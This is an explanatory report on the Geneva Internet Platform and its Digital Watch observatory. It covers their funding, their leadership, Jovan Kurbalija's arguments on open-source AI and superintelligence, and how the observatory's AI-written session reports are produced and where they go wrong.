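# The Geneva Internet Platform and its Digital Watch observatory: who leads them and how they cover AI governance

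## What are the Geneva Internet Platform and Digital Watch, and who pays for them?

The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), which the Swiss authorities launched in 2014, offers briefings, events and research on digital policy to diplomats and others in Geneva. Its observatory, Digital Watch, has published news and analysis online since 2015 and now covers artificial intelligence (AI), among other subjects. DiploFoundation, a non-profit organisation usually called Diplo, runs both. Swiss federal and cantonal authorities help pay for the work, but it is hard to establish how much they now pay.

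### Internet governance and the city of Geneva

Internet governance is the making of rules, standards and policies for the internet by governments, companies, engineers and civil society. In *Internet Governance in International Geneva*, Kende (2020) distinguishes governance *of* the internet, which deals with the shared technical resources, such as domain names, that let separate networks connect, from governance *on* the internet, which deals with what people do there. Governance on the internet grew as more of ordinary life moved online. Kende uses "internet governance" broadly enough to include AI.

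Governments first formally discussed internet governance at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 to narrow the gap in internet access between countries. During the preparations, some governments objected to the role of ICANN, the private non-profit that runs the domain name system, because the United States oversaw it. The United States gave up the last of that control in 2016. The summit did not settle the dispute, but it created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting that discusses internet policy without negotiating binding rules and has its secretariat in Geneva. The UN reviewed the results of WSIS in December 2025, in a review called WSIS+20.

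"International Geneva" refers to the UN bodies, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in the city. In 2021 it comprised 39 international organisations, 432 NGOs and the permanent missions (diplomatic offices to the UN) of 177 states, according to the Geneva cantonal government's report to its parliament, *Rapport du Conseil d'Etat au Grand Conseil sur la Genève internationale* (2022).

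Digital policy is spread across these institutions. The World Trade Organization deals with e-commerce, the UN Human Rights Council with online privacy and the International Telecommunication Union with telecommunications. In Genève internationale's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija* (2014), Diplo's founder and director said there were more than a hundred venues for internet policy, and that even the major players could not keep track of them all. Small missions have far fewer resources. The canton pays up to 3,000 francs a month towards the rent of each of 40 missions from least developed countries. Ten of the UN's 193 member states had no mission in Geneva in 2025.

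The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) was meant to do some of the work of following and explaining digital policy for small and developing countries, and it lists their needs first among the reasons for its creation. It offers diplomatic missions tailored briefings and individual consultations, and its team held more than 60 briefings and consultations in 2024. It also runs an informal Tech Attachés Circle, mainly for diplomats from small and developing states, which discussed the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI at its February 2024 meeting.

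### Diplo, the platform and the observatory

Diplo is the oldest of the three. It grew out of a project that began in 1992 at the Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies in Malta to bring information technology into diplomacy. In November 2002 the governments of Malta and Switzerland established it as an independent non-profit foundation. Its main work is teaching. It offered 30 certificate courses in 2024, and it runs a master's degree in diplomacy with the University of Malta. According to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it had 51 staff and associates and offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington. Bernardino Regazzoni, a former Swiss ambassador, chairs its seven-member board, which includes André Xuereb, Malta's ambassador for digital affairs.

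Kurbalija credited the first discussions about the GIP to Ruedi Noser, a member of the Swiss parliament, and Walter Steinlin, then president of the Swiss Commission for Technology and Innovation. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) and the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) took up the idea and launched the platform on 8 April 2014, twelve years after the foundation was set up. The launch included a debate on digital politics and an "Internet Governance Bazaar".

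The GIP is therefore an initiative of the Swiss authorities that Diplo runs, supplying the expertise, technology and administration. The two share an address in the World Meteorological Organization's building, and Kurbalija heads both. A steering committee made up of the FDFA, OFCOM and the canton oversees the platform. That membership comes from an undated GIP page whose contact person no longer appears in Diplo's 2024 staff list, so the committee may have changed since.

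Digital Watch is part of the GIP, whose account of its own structure includes no separate governing body for the observatory. It went online on 28 September 2015 in partnership with the Internet Society, an international non-profit that supports the makers of internet standards. Wentworth (2015), in *Launch of GIP Digital Watch Provides New Education Resources On Internet Governance*, explained the Society's interest by citing its survey that year, in which more than 75% of participants thought it very important to make internet governance simpler to understand. The plan was for a network of curators, perhaps including the Society's local chapters, to gather and organise existing policy material. Diplo has operated the site since its launch.

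The observatory now reaches more people than its parent. Diplo counted 798,000 active users of the Digital Watch site in 2024, up 77% from 451,213 in 2023. The annual report gives the increase as 57%, but that figure fits the growth of Diplo's own website.

### The money

Diplo's income in 2024 was €3,146,703, up from €2,864,734 in 2023, according to its annual report. It spent €2.7 million on direct costs and almost €300,000 on administration, and ended the year with a surplus of €96,409. Diplo does not break down its income by funder or project, so the accounts do not show the GIP's income separately.

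Kurbalija gave a lower figure at a Geneva Press Club panel in July 2024, where he put Diplo's annual budget for all its work worldwide "in the range of two million", without naming a currency. The accounts are a more reliable source, because the record of the panel, Digital Watch's *Session 1* (2024), is a transcript made by Diplo's AI system and carries a warning about its accuracy.

Information about the Swiss contribution is spread across documents from different years. The latest is the 2026 to 2029 plan for Switzerland's role as host to international organisations, which the Federal Council, the national government, sent to parliament.

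| Period | Payer | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | FDFA and OFCOM | Under 500,000 francs a year | The GIP, apart from Diplo's contribution in kind | Genève internationale |
| 2022 | Canton of Geneva | 65,000 francs | The GIP | Conseil d'Etat de Genève |
| 2026–29 | Swiss Confederation | 2.6 million francs a year | All the Geneva "platforms" it supports, the GIP included | Swiss Federal Council |

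The GIP's share can be no more than the 2.6 million francs and is probably much less, because the money is for platforms that bring together officials, researchers, companies and NGOs on a common theme, and the canton counted about twenty of these in Geneva in 2022. The Federal Council does not state what each receives. If the two federal offices still paid half a million francs, the upper limit Kurbalija gave in 2014, their contribution would be about a sixth of Diplo's 2024 income. This is only an illustration, because neither Diplo's accounts nor the federal plan gives the GIP's current budget.

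Diplo also receives Swiss funding that the GIP's budget would not include. It has a multi-year partnership with the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation, which it credits with strengthening its "institutional resilience". The FDFA also set up the Geneva Dialogue, a project on responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Diplo carries it out with support from the canton, a research centre at the technical university in Lausanne, the telecoms company Swisscom and the bank UBS. The canton also supports the Geneva Engage Awards, which the GIP gives to Geneva organisations for their online outreach.

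Money from outside Switzerland mostly goes to Diplo's teaching and its work with civil society. Malta pays for scholarships and maintenance of the online classroom. The European Union is the main outside funder of a four-year project, begun in 2024, to help civil society groups take part in internet governance, and the Ford Foundation supports the same cause. The US mission in Geneva backed a course on new technologies for diplomats until June 2024. One grant went directly to the observatory, from the German development agency GIZ, for research on disinformation that became a section of Digital Watch.

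The Swiss funding depends on parliament. The host-state plan is part of a 269-million-franc package, which the government announced in the Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council is investing a quarter of a billion Swiss francs* (2025) in response to the financial troubles of international organisations. The National Council, the lower house, approved it on 15 September 2025. In the chapter on new technologies, the government says it wants the bodies it supports to raise more of their own money, and that it will review its contribution in 2027 before confirming funds for 2028 and 2029. The GIP appears in that chapter, but its money is in the platforms budget, and it is unclear whether the review covers it.

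Grégoire Barbey, a journalist at the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps*, told the 2024 panel that donors to Geneva's digital NGOs were becoming scarcer and more demanding. One of his examples was the Internet Society, Digital Watch's partner when it launched, which had decided to close its Geneva office.

### The Geneva Digital Atlas

Besides the observatory, the GIP's work includes the Geneva Digital Atlas, an online directory of who does what in digital policy in Geneva, with a profile of each institution. The GIP's own entry, Digital Watch's *Geneva Internet Platform*, gives the platform's founding year, address and aims. Diplo carried out a major update of the atlas in late 2023 and condensed its contents into a pocket-sized booklet, the Geneva Digital Passport. A newly posted diplomat could use the directory to find out, for example, which office handles technical standards for AI.

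In its plan for 2026 to 2029, the Federal Council cites the 2023 edition of the Atlas for the claim that 50% of the world's digital policy is negotiated in Geneva. Kurbalija said in 2014, citing a recent Diplo study, that more than half of internet-related policy *processes* took place in the city. The GIP states on its website, citing a 2013 Diplo study, that more than half of digital policy *issues* are "addressed" there. Saying that issues are addressed in Geneva is a much weaker claim than saying that policy is negotiated there, and a count of issues or processes doesn't measure how much each one matters. The Swiss government pays for the GIP, which maps Geneva's importance, and then uses the map when it asks parliament for money for Geneva.

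### Can a Swiss platform be neutral?

The GIP calls itself a neutral and inclusive space for debate and says most global actors recognise it as a place to voice different views. Diplo also uses the word "neutral" in its 2024 report, and in the next sentence describes the GIP as "contributing directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals in the digital sphere".

Both can be true if Switzerland's aim is to be a good host, and the Federal Council's plan mostly supports that reading. The government will judge its host-state policy by measures including the number of conferences and new digital organisations in Geneva, the number of states with missions there, and how Switzerland is seen as a host. None of these measures depends on who wins a negotiation. Chinese and American diplomats can attend the same briefing and both find it fair, and Switzerland benefits from their attendance.

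The argument is weaker on matters that affect Geneva's own position. Thomas Schneider, OFCOM's director of international relations, told the 2024 panel that cities in the Netherlands, New York and some Gulf states also wanted a leading role in digital policy. He said some governments were pushing for more state control over the internet, at the expense of the "multistakeholder" approach, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. Switzerland has long promoted that approach. The GIP's funders therefore have a stake in where digital policy is made and who makes it, and Digital Watch reports on both.

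The documented safeguards for the GIP's independence are limited. Diplo is a separate foundation with two founding states and a range of funders, and Kurbalija said in 2014 that the GIP could not accept money with "any strings attached". But all three members of the steering committee are Swiss authorities that fund the platform. Schneider, whose office helps to fund and steer the GIP, is also on Diplo's list of lecturers. Such ties are common in a small policy community and are not evidence of interference. Still, the annual report has no chapter on editorial independence, and the GIP's account of its structure gives no detail beyond the names of the committee's members.

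Diplo also openly carries out Swiss policy in at least one project, the Geneva Dialogue. *M15*, a list of measures from the Swiss cybersecurity authorities (NCSC) to strengthen "digital International Geneva", puts the Dialogue under the FDFA's responsibility and gives a Diplo address as the contact.

Outside praise for the GIP and Digital Watch tends to come from partners. Wentworth called Digital Watch a "neutral resource" when she announced her organisation's partnership with it. A speech at the GIP's own awards, included in Genève internationale's *2026 Geneva Engage Awards Ceremony* (2026), commended the GIP for its "neutral and inclusive spaces". The canton helps to fund the Genève internationale website.

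Kende's study is somewhat more independent. The Fondation pour Genève, which aims to increase the city's influence, commissioned it, and Kende used the GIP's own map of internet governance issues. He argues that as the internet threatens to split between blocs of countries, governments need a neutral place to deal with the consequences, and that Switzerland is renowned for being one. He also finds weaknesses that keep Geneva from reaching its full potential. He means the neutrality of the city and the country, which helps explain why rival states would agree to meet in Geneva but has little bearing on how Diplo's staff report what they say there.

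## Who has led them, and what do the leaders argue about AI?

Jovan Kurbalija, Diplo's founder, has headed the GIP since its launch in 2014, apart from about a year in 2018 and 2019. He is also both organisations' main public voice on AI. He wants institutions to run their own open-source models, and he thinks the companies that own AI are a more urgent problem than superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both positions have serious critics.

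### Who has headed the GIP

Kurbalija is a former diplomat from Serbia with a background in international law and information technology. In 1992 he set up the unit in Malta that grew into Diplo, and he went on to both teach internet governance and take part in it. According to his staff biography, Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*, he sat on the UN Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004 and 2005, between the two WSIS summits, and was special adviser to the chairman of the IGF from 2006 to 2010. His textbook, *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, is in its eighth edition and has appeared in 11 languages, according to a 2025 profile, RegHorizon's *Jovan Kurbalija*. Some of the diplomats who use Digital Watch probably learned the subject from his book.

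Kurbalija's tenure was interrupted in July 2018, when the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. The panel was to propose ways for governments, companies and others to work together on digital technology. Kurbalija led its secretariat with Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Stephanie Borg Psaila, a lawyer and former journalist at *The Sunday Times of Malta*, replaced him as interim director of Diplo and head of the GIP, according to her Digital Watch biography, *Stephanie Borg Psaila*.

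The panel delivered its report on 10 June 2019. Two weeks later the GIP, the Swiss mission and the canton held a discussion of it in Geneva. The programme, Digital Watch's *Unpacking the High-Level Panel's report* (2019), lists Borg Psaila as interim head of the GIP and Kurbalija as an executive director of the UN secretariat. The two moderated the closing session. Kurbalija had previously headed the GIP and had helped produce the report. *Jovan Kurbalija*, a 2021 conference profile from ARIN, the North American internet registry, lists him in both posts again.

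He was still executive director of Diplo on 8 January 2026, according to the Internet Society's announcement of a webinar that day, *Diplo 2026 Forecast* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention the GIP, but RegHorizon's 2025 profile lists him in both posts, and one person has always held both at once, so he very probably still heads the platform.

### Who edits Digital Watch and who briefs diplomats

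Leading the GIP and editing its observatory are separate jobs. Borg Psaila's undated biography describes her as the editor of Digital Watch and Diplo's director for digital policy. DiploFoundation's annual report for 2024 lists her only as Director of Digital Policy and names Andrijana Gavrilović as "Editor, Digital Watch". The observatory's *Team* page calls Gavrilović "an Editor", so the two may share the role or Gavrilović may have taken it over.

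Gavrilović is also Head of Diplomatic and Policy Reporting and has coordinated that work at Diplo since 2019. Among the senior staff, her job is the most closely related to the observatory's reports from UN meetings. She was still at Diplo in January 2026, when she moderated the chat during Kurbalija's webinar.

Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's Director of Knowledge, briefs diplomats, does research and teaches, according to the College of Europe. She began as an adviser in the Romanian parliament, where she worked on technology legislation. From 2011 to 2016 she was Romania's alternate representative on the committee through which governments advise ICANN, according to her Internet Governance Forum (IGF) speaker profile. She also served on the group that advises the UN Secretary-General on the IGF's programme.

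Teleanu studied at Diplo, on its internet governance programme, and then became its senior researcher on digital policy. By 2020 she had left to work as an independent consultant, according to *Sorina Teleanu*, a page from SEEDIG, the south-east European internet governance forum that she chaired. She later returned to Diplo in her present post. These profiles describe her career and duties but don't include her views on how to govern AI, while Kurbalija's views are much easier to find.

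### The case for open-source AI

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and adapt it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through the company's service. Strictly, "open source" also covers the code and, on some definitions, information about the training data, but Kurbalija tends to use the term for open-weight models too.

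In a 2025 blog post, which Digital Watch's *The strategic shift toward open-source AI* summarises, he argues from history that open systems tend to win. In the 1980s the open internet protocol TCP/IP beat its rival OSI, and in the 1990s the free operating system Linux outpaced expensive proprietary ones. He expects AI to go the same way, because many developers working on a shared model can improve it faster and at lower cost than one company can. He saw the turning point in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model in January and the Trump administration endorsed open-source AI in July.

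In the January 2026 webinar, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), Kurbalija argued that public debate concentrates on protecting data, which is "just ingredients", while AI companies are capturing knowledge. When someone switches on an automatic summariser in an online meeting, the company behind it receives the participants' insights and reflections. A foreign ministry that runs a small model on its own servers keeps that knowledge. Kurbalija calls this "bottom-up AI", and he thinks it could favour poorer countries. A country without its own large language model could invest in schools, local knowledge and open platforms instead of competing to build data centres.

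In *Open-Access AI* (2024), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma dispute the lesson drawn from open-source software, arguing that open-weight models are not the cure-all for democratisation, innovation and accountability that their promoters describe. The analogy with Linux is weakest on who makes the product. A volunteer with an ordinary computer could write a useful piece of Linux, but training a leading AI model takes extremely expensive computing power. The supply of open models therefore depends on a few companies that choose to give them away and can stop doing so. *Open Weight Models* (2026), by the technology analyst firm RedMonk, describes how commercial developers turned to closed models partly to create a scarcity they could charge for. RedMonk found that the best American models were all closed, though the gap with open ones was narrowing.

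Kurbalija's case depends heavily on the size of that gap. In January he said that large language models had reached a plateau and that adding more chips would not produce better answers. He also predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would not be the critical development of 2026. Both forecasts were wrong. Models improved rapidly during the year, and agents took on long software and research tasks. A ministry would have lost little by choosing a small model if the largest ones had stopped improving, but because they keep improving, it has to weigh control of its knowledge against the quality of the help it gets.

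An open model does not always bring independence either. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns European governments that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Kurbalija can fairly answer that a downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker does next, but its users still rely on the maker for the next version and inherit the choices made in its training.

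Independence is hard even for Diplo, which develops AI in-house. Kurbalija estimated in the webinar that Diplo had close to 500 API connections, the links through which one piece of software uses another, and called them "a huge vulnerability".

Diplo's unsigned July 2026 essay, *The great AI schism between closed and open weight models*, supports the same cause. It discusses an open letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and Meta urged the United States to embrace open weights. The essay considers motives on both sides, noting that most of the companies in the open camp earn their money elsewhere, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to their models. It is less critical of the letter's claim that open models are safer because a worldwide community can inspect and patch them. A developer can fix a closed model for every customer at once, but nobody can recall an open model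 after release, and people who want to misuse it can decline the patch.

The essay also credits open-weight models with handling the knowledge that goes into AI transparently. But published weights do not reveal whose writing a company trained on. The company would have to disclose its training data to show that, and many developers of open-weight models do not.

### Superintelligence and the owners of AI

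An audience member at the webinar asked whether superintelligent AI might replace humanity. Kurbalija called this "not important discussion" and compared it to distracting a crying baby. He doubted that superintelligence would arrive but did not rule it out. He thought extinction risk should stay "on the radar", but that governments should first deal with current problems, such as students who let ChatGPT write their essays and stop learning to think critically. The main issue for him is whether "we are going to be ruled by people who own and develop AI". He made a similar point in a 2025 interview with the Geneva broadcaster Léman Bleu. Digital Watch's *Kurbalija* reports his fear that a few corporations will take collective knowledge and sell it back to the public.

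On the present harms of AI, Kurbalija thinks the debate on bias and ethics has become repetitive and "probably inflated", and that human rights groups neglect knowledge, education and what he calls the right to be "humanly imperfect". He judges AI governance by whether it helps a citizen with a problem. He gave the example of a man in Serbia who had built a business on YouTube and lost his channel. YouTube ignored him and his government could not help. Although Kurbalija heads an organisation that reports on international meetings, he said that he avoids the big AI summits because speakers repeat themselves and rarely address such cases.

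Jovan Kurbalija argues that ancient legal principles also apply to harm caused by AI. In an article listed on his Modern Diplomacy author page, he starts from the Babylonian king Hammurabi, whose code held builders accountable for negligence.

Kurbalija treats AI as a powerful tool in its owners' hands. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell answered this point in 2014, years before he made it in this form. In a warning quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, they agreed that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but held that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". If the owners could lose control of AI, taking power from them or sharing it more widely would not remove the danger.

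Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped to collect signatures for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they wrote that the most common concern they had heard was that such warnings distract from AI's near-term risks. They argued that people can discuss both kinds of risk, and pointed out that most of the signatories were academics with no job in the industry. Inkstick's *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks Is a False Dichotomy* likewise urges governments to prepare for both.

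Kurbalija's disagreement with them is partly about priorities, since he too would monitor the risk of extinction. But it affects his other positions. Someone who gives little weight to loss of control will see the wide release of powerful models mainly as a way to spread power, while someone who takes the danger seriously will see that it also increases the number of people who could make a disastrous mistake.

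### Cognitive proximity

Diplo has its own term, "cognitive proximity", for how it wants people and AI to work together. In his message in the 2024 annual report, Kurbalija defines it as "the intentional blending of human insight and machine capabilities" and writes that it now shapes Diplo's courses, research and public services.

Diplo uses the term differently in a post on its AI Apprenticeship, a course in which participants learn about AI by building chatbots. There it means the logical and emotional closeness that lets people share tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. Later in the post, Diplo also applies the term to AI whose output is "close to our own thinking". The three meanings are related, but the first describes a way of working, the second a relationship between colleagues and the third a quality of a machine's answers.

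Diplo's question-answering system illustrates the third meaning. Diplo has stored more than twenty years of its staff's articles, blogs and comments in a database that places passages with similar meanings near one another. When someone asks a question, the system finds the most relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer with links to the sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The writer, who works with Diplo, used the system to help draft part of the post, then polished a paragraph with Google's Gemini because it was easier, and admitted that this gave some knowledge away to Gemini.

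*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) is much more critical of such blending. It defines AI as any arrangement that hands some human cognitive labour to machines, and argues that these systems often depend on hidden human work. On this view, what looks like a machine's contribution may be a colleague's uncredited work. Diplo's links to sources partly address this by showing readers whose article the system drew on, but they do not identify the people whose writing trained the underlying language model.

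Kurbalija expects AI to end "bureaucratic diplomacy", the endless drafting of reports, and to give diplomats more time to negotiate. In *How to train diplomats for the AI era?*, he argues that AI can strengthen the core of the profession if training changes with it. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) published a more cautious view, that junior diplomats must develop judgment no algorithm can replicate, through languages, knowledge of other cultures and time with senior colleagues. Writing reports may also be part of that education, since a diplomat who summarises a meeting must decide what mattered in it. Kurbalija worries about students who have ChatGPT write their essays, and the same worry applies to young attachés who have it write their cables. His message in the annual report includes no measurements of whether Diplo's approach avoids this problem.

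### One founder, two organisations

Kurbalija's long tenure has given the GIP and Diplo continuity and a head who knows the UN processes from the inside. It also makes his opinions hard to separate from the institutions. For example, Digital Watch's item on his blog post about open source names him as the writer without mentioning that he heads the organisation that runs the site. The item ends by stating, without attributing the view to him, that openness is "more ethical and strategically effective".

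Another item, Digital Watch's *Open-source tech shapes the future of global AI governance*, reports an interview he gave to the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. In it he called the shift to open-source AI, started by DeepSeek and others, a "historic development" and suggested that China's Global Governance Initiative could open a new phase of cooperation. The item identifies him as Diplo's director but does not explain Diplo's link to the site or the newspaper's link to the party. Neither item includes a critic's view.

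Kurbalija, Diplo's director, is also the secretary and one of the seven members of the board that would normally supervise him. Three of the other six members have further ties to Diplo. Markus Kummer, a former ICANN board member, is also a Diplo senior fellow, André Xuereb is on its list of lecturers, and Isabelle Ragonesi teaches at the University of Malta, Diplo's partner for its master's degree. These ties don't prevent the board from supervising him, and people who know the work may do it better. The Swiss authorities have separate influence over the GIP through its steering committee and its funding.

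The annual report's chapter on staff lists no deputy executive director and does not explain how the board would choose a successor. The best evidence on succession is still the year in which Borg Psaila ran both organisations, although that appointment was interim and the founder came back. During that year, both organisations kept working, and the GIP launched a new version of Digital Watch on 24 June 2019.

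## How does Digital Watch produce its briefings, newsletters and trackers?

Digital Watch covers most major developments more than once. It usually publishes a short news update first, then selects the important developments for its weekly and monthly newsletters, and it keeps background information on standing pages for each issue or negotiation. People did all of this work when the site opened in 2015. Since 2023, an AI system has written many of the meeting reports, and Diplo has explained only in general terms how its staff check them.

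### From a meeting to a newsletter

Digital Watch's coverage of the UN meetings of July 2025 shows how it uses its products together. Issue 219 of its weekly newsletter, which comes out on Fridays, previewed three of the meetings: a high-level event for WSIS+20, the AI for Good summit and the last session of a UN working group on cybersecurity. Diplo published reports from the sessions, and issue 220 led with them. The July and August issue of the monthly newsletter covered the working group's result. The monthly returned to WSIS+20 in its November issue, during the negotiations, and covered the outcome in January 2026.

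Digital Watch calls its session reports "just-in-time reporting" because they appear during or soon after a meeting. At large conferences it also sends a daily summary. The 24 June edition of its *IGF 2025* (2025), for example, covered the opening day of that year's forum.

The standing pages are for readers who need the background. Tereza Horejsova of Diplo described them when she presented the new site in Brazil (Internet Governance Forum, 2015). A page on an issue such as multilingualism had an explanation of the subject, at least one update a week, and lists of the organisations and legal instruments involved. Readers could print the explanation as a primer. Horejsova said the idea came partly from a newly posted diplomat responsible for cybersecurity, who had asked where to find everything she needed to get started.

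A process page covers one negotiation instead of a whole subject. In 2024 Digital Watch had such pages for WSIS+20 and for the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted that September. Other pages describe organisations. On its home page, Digital Watch describes its scope as "50+ issues, 500+ actors, 5+ processes".

The weekly newsletter is mostly a news digest, sometimes with a section on the past week in Geneva. The monthly newsletter has longer analysis and expert interviews. An undated page from the Geneva Internet Platform lists the monthly in English, French and Portuguese. In 2024 Diplo listed only English and French editions, which it prepared with the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, the association of French-speaking countries.

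### Seven baskets, and where AI fits

Digital Watch divides digital policy into more than 50 issues, up from 42 in 2015, and sorts them into seven "baskets": infrastructure, cybersecurity, human rights, legal, economic, development and sociocultural. Kurbalija drew up the scheme in 1997 and later used it in his textbook and in Diplo's courses. According to Digital Watch, the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development adopted the scheme for a report mapping international internet policy issues.

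Digital Watch treats AI as a separate issue, but none of its seven baskets is named after it. By June 2026 the site's *All Updates* page had an eighth heading, "Technologies". AI would fit there, though the policy questions it raises belong under several headings. For example, privacy is a human rights issue and chip exports are an economic one.

A reader who followed only one of Digital Watch's baskets would miss much of its AI coverage. The observatory's AI system tags each point in a session report with one or more baskets. In a report from February 2026, it filed a remark about whether AI can trust a website under "Legal and regulatory" and "Sociocultural", and the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) work on AI governance under "Legal and regulatory" and "Infrastructure".

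### The briefings

The monthly briefing began as a spoken counterpart to the newsletter. On the last Tuesday of each month, at one o'clock Geneva time, Diplo's staff spent an hour summarising the month's developments and answering questions. People could attend in Geneva or online. In 2018 the GIP added local hubs around the world, where groups could discuss the briefing and contribute a regional view.

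The series has probably ended, or at least changed form. The Digital Watch page that describes the last-Tuesday schedule may be out of date, since it cites the seventh edition of Kurbalija's textbook, which is now in its eighth. An undated Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) page still offers monthly "zoomed-out" updates. But DiploFoundation's account of the GIP's work in 2024 mentions neither the monthly series nor its hubs around the world, although it covers a public event on the Global Digital Compact, briefings on neurotechnology and AI safety, and consultations on cybersecurity.

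The same account gives the dates of eight meetings of the GIP's Tech Attachés Circle for Geneva diplomats. Five dealt with the Global Digital Compact. The Circle went through the first draft in April, when governments could still change it, and in October discussed what the finished text meant for Geneva. Four meetings had AI in the title, including one in January on predictions for the year and one in July on AI tools. The last meeting, in December, looked ahead to WSIS+20.

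The Circle suits an attaché from a small mission better than a general monthly round-up would, because it can focus on the text under negotiation. But it doesn't replace the old monthly briefing for people outside Geneva, since anyone with an internet connection could ask the staff questions there.

### How much it publishes, and for how many

In 2024 Digital Watch published more than 3,000 updates, or about eight a day, along with 48 weekly newsletters and ten monthly ones. It published ten monthly issues again in 2025 (numbers 96 to 105), and by June 2026 its *All Updates* page had reached number 109, for April 2026. The weekly newsletter reached number 226 in August 2025 and at least number 239 later that year. Digital Watch says it relies on more than 30 digital policy experts around the world.

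These are the organisation's own figures. Outsiders can check the newsletter numbers against the archive, but not the audience figures, such as the 798,000 active users in 2024. Web analytics tools commonly count browsers or devices, so a diplomat who reads the site on a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. The total also doesn't separate diplomats, for whom Diplo mainly designed the site, from other users.

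### What the AI does

In 2015 Horejsova stressed that people handled everything on Digital Watch. Curators chose the events, organisations and documents and wrote the updates. She also said that neither the Swiss authorities nor the Internet Society had ever discussed with the team how it presented information.

Digital Watch's method changed in 2023, when DiploFoundation began using AI to report on events. Diplo first tried this at a UN Security Council event that May, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). It then used the system at the IGF and at eWeek, a conference run by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In the same year, it relaunched Digital Watch as an "AI-supported" observatory.

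By 2024 Diplo was using AI to help select and translate material and to report on meetings. Its AI reports included searchable transcripts, highlights from each speaker, summaries by theme and knowledge graphs, which are diagrams of how people and ideas connect. The system's main advantage is how many sessions it can cover. A conference like the IGF runs many at once, and Horejsova had called it a challenge to follow them all. In its 2024 review, Diplo counted more than 120 session reports from eWeek alone, plus personalised daily digests.

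Diplo calls this a "hybrid" model and says the tool combines language processing with the expertise of its subject and language specialists, but it doesn't explain what the specialists do to a given report. According to a July 2024 notice on the reports, Digital Watch published the AI's output in its original form and could not guarantee its accuracy. According to a February 2026 notice, the material is "presented as-is, including potential errors", though Diplo strives for accuracy. "As-is" suggests that nobody edits the text before it goes online. For the daily updates and newsletters, Diplo refers only to "AI-assisted curation", so a reader can't tell whether a particular item started as an AI draft.

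### The Geneva Engage Awards

Errors in a session report are easiest to find when someone has published the facts separately. The Geneva Internet Platform did this for the Geneva Engage Awards, which it has run since 2016. After the eleventh ceremony, on 3 February 2026, it published the winners' scores and the scoring method.

The GIP assessed 172 international organisations, NGOs and permanent missions on their social media activity and on how easily people could find them through Google. To measure the second, it searched for 500 topics from 50 cities and gave points to each organisation whose website appeared in the top ten results. It capped extreme values so that one huge account could not dominate, converted each indicator to a 25-point scale and added the scores. UNCTAD won among international organisations, the International AIDS Society among NGOs and Indonesia among the missions.

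Missions from the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states received 13 extra points, which the GIP calls a "fairness metric". Rwanda, which is both landlocked and one of the least developed countries, came second with 162 points, ahead of France with 160 and Israel with 159. Without the bonus it would have had 149 points and come fourth. The GIP presents the high placing of Indonesia and Rwanda as one of its most striking findings, and as a sign that emerging voices are "effectively using digital tools". Indonesia's win supports that reading, but Rwanda's second place is weaker evidence because it depended on the bonus. The GIP also reports, however, that Rwanda's engagement rates were often double or triple those of larger bodies.

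The GIP gave two special awards. For the web accessibility award, it used an automated test to choose 18 sites, then inspected their code and tried them with a keyboard and a screen reader. Canada's mission won. The new AI Leadership Award went to the ITU. The GIP based that choice on "insights" from its Geneva Digital Atlas and published no scores for it.

### Checking one session report

Digital Watch's *The Geneva Engage Awards ceremony session* (2026) opens with a summary, key points and a list of speakers, followed by a longer report and the transcript. The AI system then breaks each speech into separate arguments, with the evidence for each, and gives the speaker's words per minute. Lists of agreements, disagreements, takeaways, action items and unresolved questions follow.

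One session can show what kinds of mistakes reach readers, but it isn't enough to estimate an error rate for the thousands of pages Digital Watch publishes. This session was also fairly easy, since most of the speeches were short and in English, and many of the names were familiar to Diplo.

The report gets the main facts right, including the winners, runners-up and honourable mentions, the 500 search terms and the 50 cities. It also corrects an error in the transcript, which calls Rwanda's mission the "Permanent Mission of Urbana". Digital Watch's *Geneva Engage Awards spotlight digital trust in the AI era* (2026), a conventional news update on the same event, names the same winners in far fewer words.

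The mistakes are mostly in the details. The longer report's title wrongly places the ceremony in 2024. The system also mixed up the two data analysts, Katarina Bojović and Anja Đajić. It credited Đajić with Bojović's question about whether someone in Jakarta or Nairobi would find a Geneva source or end up on Wikipedia, and credited Bojović with Đajić's description of a new analysis of the AI-written answers that Google puts above its search results. It also presented that analysis as part of the awards' scoring, although the GIP's published method uses only ordinary search rankings.

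In the transcript, Bojović appears to say that the scores included LinkedIn and, moments later, that they did not. According to the GIP's analysis, the platforms were X, Facebook and Instagram, so the longer report is correct that the analysts left LinkedIn out.

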